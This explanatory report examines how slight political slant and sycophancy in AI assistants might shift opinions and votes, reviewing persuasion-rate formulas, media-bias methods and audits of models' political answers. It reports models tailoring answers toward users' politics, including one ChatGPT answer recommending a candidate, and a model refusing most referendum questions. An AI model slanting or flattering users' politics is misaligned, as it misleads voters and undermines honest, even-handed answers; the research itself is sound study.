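# Estimating how far slight political slant in AI assistants shifts public opinion and votes

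## What is being estimated

An AI assistant is a general-purpose system that answers people's questions in conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The term here also covers the AI-written answers that appear in search results. People ask these systems about politics, and the answers often lean slightly to one side. Slant is a systematic lean, which can come from what an answer includes, what it stresses or how it is worded, even when every statement is accurate. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few systems, so a lean too slight for a reader to notice could in principle change a country's opinions or an election result. The effect of that lean can be defined in several ways, and anyone who wants to estimate it has to choose a definition first.

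In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise two episodes of American history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to departments of ethnic studies. The summaries were factually accurate but framed the events in a liberal way, even though nobody had told the model to take a side. Slant that appears without such an instruction is default slant. User-aligned slant follows the politics of the person asking, so it leans left for one user and right for another.

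### From an answer to a vote

In an invented example, a voter with no firm view asks an assistant whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The answer contains no errors, but it spends two paragraphs on what low-paid workers would gain and one sentence on the jobs employers might cut, and it calls only the job losses "disputed". Without the answer, she would have put her support at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. After reading it, she puts it at 53. A month later she has forgotten most of the answer, and her support is 51. On election day she chooses between two candidates who differ on the minimum wage and a dozen other matters, and the remaining one-point shift makes her very slightly more likely to pick the one who favours the rise. Most voters in her position would still make the same choice, because it was never that close, and the effect on the election consists of the few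 votes that change.

Each step in this chain is a quantity with its own evidence: how strongly the answers lean, how many people receive them and how often, how far one answer shifts a reader's opinion, how much of that shift lasts, and how much of the lasting shift carries over into votes. These quantities roughly multiply, so if any one of them is near zero, the total effect is too. For example, even a persuasive answer has little total effect if hardly anyone reads it.

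Political scientists have long distinguished reading a message from being persuaded by it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use John Zaller's terms for the two steps, "receive" and "accept", and criticize research on AI persuasion for mostly measuring acceptance. Participants in an experiment receive the message because researchers show it to them, whereas a campaign has to pay for attention. In ordinary use of an assistant, users bring their own questions, so nobody has to pay for their attention, and their exposure is limited by how often they ask about politics.

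Chen and colleagues also measured how much of an effect lasts. They instructed a model to argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support for immigrants' access to benefits rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale immediately after the conversation, and the difference was still 0.206 points five weeks later. The carry-over rate, the share of an opinion change that remains from one period to the next, was therefore about 57% over five weeks. The effect of a slight lean in an answer about something else might fade faster than the effect of this deliberate persuasion, because the reader has less of an argument to remember, or more slowly, because she never noticed anything to resist.

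### Units, and why chance matters

When the outcome is yes or no, such as backing a policy or voting for a party, researchers measure the change in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 51% is one point, but also a 2% increase in the number of supporters. When the outcome is a rating, they often divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are, so that they can compare results on different scales. In the history experiment, readers of the default GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), and readers of Wikipedia's summaries averaged 3.47. Shu and colleagues report this gap of 0.10 as 0.14 SD, which implies an SD of about 0.7. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the Wikipedia group to about its 56th percentile.

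An opinion shift measured in standard deviations (SDs) doesn't convert to votes at a fixed rate, because the number of people who switch parties depends on how many were already close to switching.

The figures from the history experiment support a claim about cause because chance decided which of the 1,912 participants read which summaries. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, so any later difference too large for luck to explain comes from the treatment. When people choose their own sources, the groups may differ from the start. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, discuss a 2003 survey in which 33% of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, against 22% of the whole sample. The channel may have misled its viewers, or people who already believed this may have preferred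 the channel. Similarly, if a survey showed that heavy users of assistants hold distinctive opinions, the assistants may have shaped those opinions, or people who already held them may use assistants more.

### Compared with what

An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The comparison condition is what people would have read or used in place of the assistant. If they would have read nothing, the effect includes everything the answer taught them, slanted or not. If they would have used ordinary search or Wikipedia, the effect comes from replacing that source, and whatever slant it has, with the assistant. Comparing the slanted assistant with a neutral but otherwise identical one isolates the effect of the slant. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) used this last kind of comparison, with Democrats and Republicans interacting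 with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which they had.

The choice of alternative can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose 52% of people support a higher minimum wage after reading the assistant's answer, and support after the alternatives would have been as follows (all figures are invented).

| What people would have used instead | Support after using it | Effect of the assistant |
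|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | +3 points |
| A neutral assistant | 51% | +1 point |
| Wikipedia | 52% | 0 |
| Ordinary search | 54% | −2 points |

In this example, a balanced account of the facts raises support for the policy by two points, and the assistant's slant adds one more. The search results favor the policy more strongly than the assistant does. The assistant therefore raises support by three points compared with no information, but lowers it by two compared with the search results.

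Something like this happened in Virginia in 2005. *Does the Media Matter?* (Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, 2009) reports an experiment on 3,347 households that took neither of the region's two main newspapers. Shortly before an election for governor, some of them, chosen at random, were given a free ten-week subscription to either the liberal-leaning Washington Post or the conservative-leaning Washington Times. Among people who reported voting, the Post raised support for the Democrat by 11.2 points compared with receiving no paper, and the Times raised it by 7.4 points. The Times therefore moved votes 3.8 points towards the Republican compared with the Post, but towards the Democrat compared with no paper. The gap between the two papers could easily be chance (p = 0.44), and the estimate for the Times alone falls short of the usual threshold for significance, so the experiment is more an illustration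 than proof. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the papers' slant mattered less than their shared coverage of war casualties and political scandals in a bad season for Republicans. An assistant that leaned right could help the left in the same way, if the facts it passed on were bad enough for the right.

Measuring an effect against a real alternative does not require agreement on where the political centre lies. DellaVigna and Kaplan make this argument about Fox News, whose arrival changed the news available in a town in the same direction whether one regards the channel as right-wing or as the centre among liberal rivals. Comparing an assistant with a neutral one requires first deciding what neutral means, but it is still the right comparison for a developer considering whether to remove a lean. A historian who wants to know whether the spread of assistants changed politics needs to compare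 assistants with the mixture of searching, reading and talking they displaced, which varies from person to person.

### Net and gross movement

Suppose slanted answers move three people in a hundred towards a party and two away from it. Gross movement is five points. The net shift (movement towards one side minus movement towards the other, across the whole population) is one point, and only the net shift changes who wins.

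Default slant pushes all users the same way, so most of its effect should remain after the subtraction, minus whatever is offset by users who react against it. User-aligned slant mostly cancels. If it moved every left-wing user two points further left and every right-wing user two points further right, a country split evenly between them would show no net shift, even though its citizens would be further apart. The 0.10 difference in the history experiment is also an average, so it might mean that everyone moved a tenth of a step, that one reader in ten moved a whole step, or that larger movements in both directions nearly cancelled.

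*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) reports that language models look moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on particular topics offset one another. A voter who asks about one topic gets the slant on that topic, so an assistant with no average slant could still shift an election in which one issue dominated people's questions.

### Opinions, votes and margins

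There is little evidence that a given change in attitude always produces the same change in votes. In the Virginia experiment, the newspapers appeared to change votes without any significant effect on opinions about policy, parties or the president.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between attitudes and actions more directly. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The second experiment raised signing by 19.7 points and support for the petition by 0.15 SD. But the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. Supplying information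 about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest on signatures. With so few versions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, and signing a petition a few minutes after a conversation is a much smaller decision than choosing a government. Even so, estimating votes by multiplying an attitude effect by a fixed fraction assumes that larger effects on attitudes bring proportionally larger effects on behaviour, which these experiments failed to confirm.

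Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A party can likewise gain in an election by converting opponents or by getting sympathisers to the polls. A voter who switches between two parties changes the lead by two votes, because one party loses a vote and the other gains it, while a sympathiser who would otherwise have stayed at home changes it by one.

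In a two-party race, an effect looks twice as large on the margin (the gap between the parties) as on vote share. If the race moves from 50–50 to 51–49, the winner's share rises by one point and the margin by two. The size of an effect also depends on whom the percentage covers. The Post's 11.2 points among people who voted fall to 7.2 when the calculation includes everyone and counts non-voters as not having backed the Democrat.

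Many studies also rely on people to report their own votes. In the Virginia follow-up survey, 73% of respondents said they had voted, but turnout was 57% in state records for the larger group that Gerber and colleagues could trace.

### The persuasion rate

A half-point change in an election result might come from a source with a large audience and little influence over it, or from one with a small audience and a great deal. The persuasion rate separates the two. It is the share of exposed people not already on the favoured side whom the exposure brings over. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, use it to put studies of advertising, canvassing and news on a common footing, and write it as

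f = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here T marks the treated group and C the comparison group. In each group, y is the share that supports the favoured side and e is the share exposed to the message, while y_0 is the share that would support that side if nobody were exposed.

Suppose an assistant is available in one set of districts but not in another, otherwise similar set. Where it is available, 10% of voters have received politically relevant answers from it, and support for a party is 0.5 points higher. Support without exposure is 50%. Dividing 0.5 points by the 10-point difference in exposure gives 5%, or five extra supporters for every hundred people exposed. Fifty of the hundred would have supported the party anyway, so the five came from the other fifty, and the persuasion rate is 10%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give a more extreme example, in which a mailing raises turnout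 by one point. If 10% of people received it and 80% would have voted regardless, it persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the expected shift, which is the persuasion rate times exposure times the share not yet on the favoured side. In the invented case, that is 10% × 10% × 50%, or 0.5 points. Forecasts for assistants can use the formula this way if the persuasion rate comes from a message of similar strength.

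The formula comes from a simple model in which each group's support equals y_0 plus the exposed share times f times (1 − y_0). Subtracting the comparison group's equation from the treated group's and rearranging gives f. The model holds only under certain assumptions, most of which are in doubt for AI assistants.

The persuasion rate is valid only if exposure is random, or as good as random. The formula gives a rate of 14% for the survey about weapons in Iraq, but that figure doesn't measure persuasion if people who already held the belief sought out the channel.

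The rate also has to be the same for everyone. If it varies, the data describe only the people whose exposure differed because of the treatment, and y_0 should be their support, which may differ from the population's. If 80% of the newly exposed voters in the invented case had already backed the party, the same five extra supporters would have come from twenty people, a persuasion rate of 25%. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) works out the range of rates that are possible without this assumption. The smallest possible rate for the whole population is the difference in support divided by the share of the comparison group not on the favoured side, here 0.5 over 50, or 1%. With only 10% of voters exposed, there is no useful upper limit, because the data don't show how the other 90% would have reacted.

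The formula assumes that exposure moves nobody the other way. Suppose that exposure wins over 15% of a party's non-supporters and repels 5% of its supporters, with the two groups equal in size. The net gain is five per hundred people exposed, and the formula again gives 10%, although the true share won over is 15%. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, show that when such backlash is possible, the ratio is only a lower bound on the true share. User-aligned slant violates the assumption because it pushes different users in opposite directions.

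Finally, the estimate can depend on how researchers define exposure. DellaVigna and Kaplan counted the 94% of households that kept their free subscription as exposed, and calculated a persuasion rate of 11% for the Washington Post in Virginia. Jun and Lee reanalysed 701 participants from the same experiment, but counted as exposed only those who read a newspaper at least several times a week. Under that definition, the free subscription raised exposure by only about six percentage points, while support differed by five points. The formula therefore gave a persuasion rate of 110%, which is impossible for a share of people. Their own bounds for the whole population ran from 7% to 63%. Researchers studying an AI assistant could likewise count everyone with an account as exposed, or only those who asked about a candidate last month.

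Researchers seldom observe y_0, so they use the comparison group's support in its place. This approximation introduces little error when few people in that group are exposed or when the effect is small. However, comparison groups usually include some exposed people. Of the 965 households that Gerber and colleagues assigned to the Post, 75 were already on its subscription list, and a similar share of the comparison group was probably receiving it. The problem is larger for assistants in general use. If 40% of the comparison group and 50% of the treated group had received slanted answers in the invented case, and the comparison group's support stood at 50%, support without any exposure would be 48%. The persuasion rate would then be 9.6%, so the approximation makes little difference here. The bigger limitation is that comparing the two groups measures only the effect of the additional ten points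 of exposure.

### Where the evidence comes from

Three bodies of research provide numbers for the chain. In search-ranking experiments, researchers change the order of results about candidates and measure how people's preferences change. Economists who study news slant look for natural experiments, events that expose some people but not others to a slanted outlet for reasons unrelated to their politics. One example is the staggered arrival of Fox News on American cable systems. DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* estimates that the channel raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that got it. In experiments with language models, the systems on which assistants run, participants read a model's answers or converse with it, and researchers compare their views with those of people who did something else.

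## Measuring the slant of an assistant's answers

Before researchers can estimate how slanted answers affect voters, they need to know how far the answers lean and in which direction. Economists faced this problem with newspapers and television, and partly solved it by comparing journalists' language with that of politicians, whose voting records show their political positions. An assistant is harder to measure than a newspaper because it writes a new answer to each question and may adapt it to the user. Researchers therefore have to decide what to ask, how to word it and who should appear to be asking.

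### How economists measured slant in the news

In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), Groseclose and Milyo counted how often 20 American news outlets cited think tanks and other policy groups, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. Each member has a score, from roughly 0 to 100, for how liberal their votes are. If a newspaper cited one group twice as often as another, it received the score of a member whose speeches had the same two-to-one ratio. By this measure, the average New York Times article resembled the average speech by Joe Lieberman, a Democratic senator. The score reflects which sources journalists cite, not whether their reporting is accurate.

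Whether a score counts as left-leaning or right-leaning depends on the chosen centre. Groseclose and Milyo used the average member of Congress in the late 1990s, adjusted to resemble the average voter more closely. They added imaginary liberal members for Washington, D.C., which has no voting representation, and gave more weight to senators from populous states. The resulting centre was about 50, and 18 of the 20 outlets fell to the left of it. Groseclose and Milyo acknowledge that nearly all the outlets might count as right-leaning if the centre were based on worldwide opinion.

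The result is also fragile. VoxEU's *Fair and balanced after all* reports Brendan Nyhan's objection that journalists and politicians often cite think tanks for different reasons. It also reports John Gasper's finding that the liberal bias essentially disappears without citations of a single group, the National Taxpayers Union.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, counted phrases instead of think tanks, which let them measure 433 daily newspapers. They started with the 2005 Congressional Record, the transcript of debates in Congress, and counted how often each party used two- and three-word phrases. They dropped phrases that newspapers rarely print, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and very common ones, such as "third quarter". For the rest they computed a chi-squared statistic, which is large when the parties use a phrase at different rates and use it often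 enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. They kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length. The Republican phrases included "war on terror" and "tax relief", and the Democratic ones included "war in Iraq" and "tax breaks".

Next they estimated how the use of each phrase changes with a legislator's politics:

f = a + b × y

Here y is George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state, and f is the phrase's share of all the member's uses of the thousand phrases. The slope b is positive for phrases that members from more Republican places use more. For a newspaper, f is known and y is not, so Gentzkow and Shapiro ran the relationship backwards and found the y that best fits all the phrases together:

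estimated y = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

The sums run over the thousand phrases, so a phrase whose use has nothing to do with politics (b = 0) adds nothing.

Suppose the estimate uses only two phrases for the federal tax on inherited wealth, "death tax" and "estate tax." Members of Congress say "death tax" in 30% of their references to the tax if Bush won 40% of the vote in their districts, and in 70% if he won 60%. The slope for "death tax" is then 2, because its use rises by 40 points when Bush's share rises by 20, and the slope for "estate tax" is −2. A newspaper that prints "death tax" in 40% of its references gets an estimate of 45%, meaning that its wording matches that of a member from a district where Bush won 45% of the vote.

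Those figures are invented, but the two phrases did divide Congress. When Republicans used one of the two phrases in 2005, they chose "death tax" 89% of the time, compared with 15% for Democrats. The share was about 43% in the Washington Times and about 7% in the Washington Post, which on this pair alone would put the Post to the left of the average Democrat. But a reporter might use "estate tax" simply because it is the tax's legal name. Counting a thousand phrases reduces the effect of such accidents but doesn't eliminate it. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to exclude the Chicago Defender newspaper because its frequent use of "African American" put it more than 13 standard deviations from the average.

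They checked the method on members of Congress, whose politics they already knew. The estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the true values, so politics explained about 37% of the variation (0.61 squared) and the rest was noise. For newspapers, the index had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' ratings of how conservative each paper was. Unlike Groseclose and Milyo, they didn't define a political centre, so their index can show that one newspaper is to the right of another but not that either is unbiased.

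### Tests built for assistants

The most common test is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites an audit in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. Questionnaires cost little to run and make models easy to compare, but whoever writes one also decides where its centre lies. They also don't resemble ordinary use, since few people ask an assistant whether it strongly agrees with a slogan.

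In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let readers, rather than researchers, decide where the political centre lies. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans rate the slant of the answers. The raters compared answers side by side without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) lists 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people. Both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models to lean towards the Democrats. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, particularly among Republicans.

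The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence than the Republicans', because people tend to see bias in positions far from their own. Republicans might rate a centrist answer as left-leaning, but Democrats should rate it as right-leaning. Readers can still miss some slant, such as when an answer leaves out an argument. Omissions are easier to spot when comparing two answers side by side than when asking one assistant one question.

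Developers have their own tests. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics for *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), with one request in each pair from each political side. One might call for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without the standing instructions used in their consumer products, so users of those products may have received somewhat different answers.

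Paired requests, which ask a model to write an essay for each side, don't require agreement on where the political centre is, because each essay is the standard for judging the other. However, they only test whether a model helps both sides equally well when asked to take a side. A model could do this perfectly and still lean left when a user asks a neutral question, which is when default slant matters.

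OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts that are closer to ordinary questions. They cover 100 topics, each with five versions worded from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3.

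Such a score measures the amount of bias but not its direction. Two models could both score 0.1, one by favouring the left and the other by favouring the right, so the score can't serve as the slant term in an estimate of net shift. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of bias, but those responses include recipes, computer code and homework as well as politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political responses could be biased. The test also left out answers that draw on web search.

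Both companies, like most recent audits, used language models as judges because there were too many answers for people to read. Model judges are at least consistent with one another. In Anthropic's test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of judgements about even-handedness, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used three judges, which ranked answers from left to right in nearly the same order (correlations of at least 0.91). They agreed less on how far an answer moved after the user revealed an identity and an opinion (correlations between 0.38 and 0.76).

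Agreement among model judges doesn't guarantee accuracy, because models that share a lean could all rate a left-leaning answer as neutral. Fu and colleagues therefore study only the differences between answers' scores. They assume that a judge's lean shifts each score by about the same amount, so subtracting one score from another removes it. A claim that one answer is to the left of another is therefore safer than a claim that either is to the left of the centre.

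### Short answers from six products

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested the models behind six assistants with political questions designed by researchers. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) reports that each model had to answer in 30 words with personalisation off, and that a reporter recorded whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column below is the share of answers that gave only the left's position minus the share that gave only the right's.

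| Assistant or developer | Only left | Only right | Both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 points |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 points |
| Gab (Arya) | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 points |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 points |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 points |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 points |

Arya scored left of centre, although Gab, a right-wing social network, markets it as conservative. Grok and Gemini had the same net lean, but Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok gave only one side in almost three out of four answers. Those one-sided answers were split almost evenly between left and right.

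ChatGPT's 3% was one answer, which implies about 30 questions, so changing one answer would move any figure in the table by about three points. The 30-word limit probably made answers more one-sided than usual, since a longer answer has room for the other side's case. But the limit can't fully explain the one-sidedness, because Gemini presented both sides within the same limit.

Claude did much better in Anthropic's paired test than in this one. The two tests used different versions of Claude, but both results could be correct even for a single version, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still mention only the left's argument in a short reply.

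### The same models on a questionnaire and on referendums

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) uses Swiss politics to test how much the measured lean depends on the test used. Swiss candidates fill in a questionnaire called Smartvote before elections so that voters can compare their views with the candidates'. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers on 67 policy questions with those of 184 elected members of parliament. He then gave nine leading models the government's official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and compared their yes or no answers with the recommendations of six parties. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the referendum questions in the main version of the test, which left eight models.

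On Smartvote, all 66 models clustered to the left of the average member of parliament. The eight leading models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and less with each party further right. The average correlation between a party's position from left to right and its agreement with a model was −0.77 on Smartvote but +0.34 on the referendums, where most models agreed most with the Centre party. The models were four points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre on Smartvote, but 22 points closer to the Centre on the referendums. All eight shifted in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the smallest the test can produce with only eight models.

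Barmettler favours the explanation that models support progressive principles but answer more cautiously on specific bills that have costs. Left-wing parties propose change more often, so a model that rejects change will agree with them less often without being more right-wing. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Voters would be getting answers slanted towards the status quo, which a left–right scale doesn't measure.

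A model may also look centrist because it repeats vote results from its training data. GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome of 47 of the 48 votes, and its training data may have included many of those results. Barmettler argues that memorised outcomes would not determine which party a model's answers match. But parties near the centre can be expected to end up on the winning side more often than parties at the edges, so repeating past results would make a model look centrist. The models he could test on votes held after their release matched those outcomes about as often as earlier ones, which is evidence against memorisation, although there were few such votes.

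Smartvote allows four answers from yes to no, while the referendums allow only two, so part of the fall in agreement with every party comes from the coarser scale. The language of the question also mattered. Among the proposals it answered, Mistral's model said yes to 17% in German and 82% in Romansh. Both instruments also forced a one-word reply, whereas an ordinary user gets paragraphs. The study is good evidence that a questionnaire score doesn't carry over to concrete decisions, but much weaker evidence that ordinary answers about those decisions are centrist.

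### Slant that follows the user

All these tests give the model no information about the user, but real users reveal something of their politics, sometimes just by their choice of words. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models the same questions in the vocabulary of opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On a five-point scale, the models' stance moved by an average of 0.74 points towards the side whose terms the question used. Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed commercial models.

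Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect (1.14 points), though some of that may come from answers agreeing with the assumption itself. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues kept the question the same but added a short biography of the user, stating the user's ideology changed the answers far more than stating their race, gender, age or education.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is one source of user-aligned slant in political answers. Timoneda traces it to training, in which people rank a model's draft answers and tend to prefer agreeable ones, so the model learns to produce more of them. Fu and colleagues tested two triggers separately by giving 13 models either a user's opinion on a policy dilemma or only a label for the user's voter type. Models that responded strongly to opinions didn't necessarily respond strongly to labels. When a user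 supplied both, the answer generally moved less than the sum of the two separate effects.

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers. In each, the user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's system shifted its answers towards each user's views, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without adopting their view, and almost never answered anyone else. Grok shifted towards conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with every user. Pressing twice probably drew out positions that a casual question wouldn't.

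These results suggest that the Washington Post's figure for ChatGPT may not apply to every user. The Post's reporter gave no personal details when asking questions, and the model presented only the left's case in 80% of answers. A conservative might have received quite different answers if the system already had information about their politics.

Findings differ on whether models accommodate liberals or conservatives more. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative prompts did. Timoneda cites work by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models adapted more to conservatives when users stated their identity. Both findings may hold, because the first test varied the wording of the prompt and the second varied the identity of the user.

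### ChatGPT in the last days before the 2026 midterms

For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton measured user-aligned slant in people's own ChatGPT accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, they recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which had competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics in a survey that was not shared with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that used their accounts to ask ChatGPT a set of questions about the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

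The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Each setting needed two answers because ChatGPT words its answers differently every time, so some difference in slant will appear by chance. The researchers measured the effect of memory as the average gap between answers with and without memory, minus the average gap between answers given under the same setting. Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They received the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

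Answers with and without memory differed, in either direction, by 0.12 SD more than chance variation would explain (p < 0.001), or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. In a separate calculation, memory moved answers 0.10 SD (about 0.08 points) towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05). The evidence that memory changes the slant is therefore stronger than the evidence that it favours the user's side.

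The judges found only two open endorsements in 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for, both with memory on. The rest of the difference seems to come from emphasis, since the researchers found no substantial change in the sources ChatGPT cited or in its tone. Memory changed the slant most for questions about news.

In one of the project's own examples, memory made a slanted answer balanced, although the project describes its results as a move towards more partisan slant. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices asked whom to vote for and received an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, a shift towards the Republicans. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, memory moved the rating from 0 to −3, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate.

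The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The 160 volunteers agreed to install an extension and could hide parts of answers before sharing them, so they may not represent ChatGPT's users. The design could also understate how much answers vary between users. Even with memory off, a model often has access to a user's name and approximate location. Every participant also sent questions the researchers had worded, which removes the effect of users' own vocabulary that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found.

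### What an average leaves out

The slant a particular user receives can be written as a sum:

s = d + a × u

Here d is the default slant, a is the strength of the user-aligned slant, and u is −1 for a Democrat and +1 for a Republican. On the Princeton scale, an assistant with d = −0.5 and a = 0 gives everyone answers rated −0.5. One with d = −0.5 and a = 0.4 gives Democrats answers rated −0.9 and Republicans answers rated −0.1. If the two groups are equally large, the average is −0.5 in both cases because the a terms cancel. An assistant with d = 0 and a = 2 would average zero and look neutral, even though it gave each side strongly partisan answers.

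A researcher has to vary *u* to find *a*. Half the difference in slant between the answers Republicans and Democrats receive equals *a*, as long as both groups ask the same questions. The Princeton design estimates *a* by comparing each person's answers with memory on and off. An audit that sends every question from a blank account can measure only *d*.

The average also no longer measures d accurately if the assistant accommodates one side more than the other, or if one side uses it more. Suppose that an assistant with no default slant moves one point towards Republican users and not at all towards Democrats. Its average would be +0.5 with equal numbers of each, and +0.2 if only a fifth of its users were Republicans. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped moving towards liberal users on abortion but still moved towards conservatives. He argues that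 a single bias score would miss this change.

### From a slant score to an effect

A slant score describes text, and converting it into a change of opinion requires evidence about readers. The Princeton shift of 0.08 points is a difference in how two language models rated some answers. Experiments on people are needed to show whether it moves a voter by a tenth of a percentage point or not at all. The assistant with the highest slant score may not even have the largest effect. Groseclose and Milyo thought it reasonable to believe that a biased outlet that passes for centrist influences readers more than an openly partisan editorial page. If so, users may most heavily discount answers from the models that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters saw as most slanted.

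The score also depends on the mix of questions. Anthropic gave every pair of prompts equal weight and noted that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public. To estimate the effect on opinion, each topic should be weighted by how often users ask about it. If an assistant's answers average −1 on abortion and 0 on taxes, an audit with equal numbers of questions on each would give a score of −0.5. But if users ask nine questions about taxes for every one about abortion, the answers they read have an average slant of −0.1.

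## Counting who is exposed, and how often

A slanted political answer can affect only the people who receive one. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but most of them live outside any given country, and most of what they ask has nothing to do with politics. To estimate the effect on an election, researchers need to know how many of a country's adults ask assistants about politics, how often they ask, and how many of them vote.

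Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, a report by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. They found that 49% ever use a chatbot and 34% use one at least several times a week. A much smaller share ask chatbots about elections, though estimates of that share differ between surveys.

### Why surveys range from 8% to 40%

In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, about two weeks before the midterms, 8% said they were using AI chatbots for information about the election (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), by Caucus AI and the pollster Change Research, gives 15% for a sample of 1,892 registered voters in May. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a third figure, 40%, from the National Conference on Citizenship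 and the Carter Center.

| Survey | Who answered | What counts as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Van Green) | US adults | Are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Change Research (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*) | Registered voters | Very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| NCoC and Carter Center (cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project) | US adults | Have used AI for election-related information | 40% |

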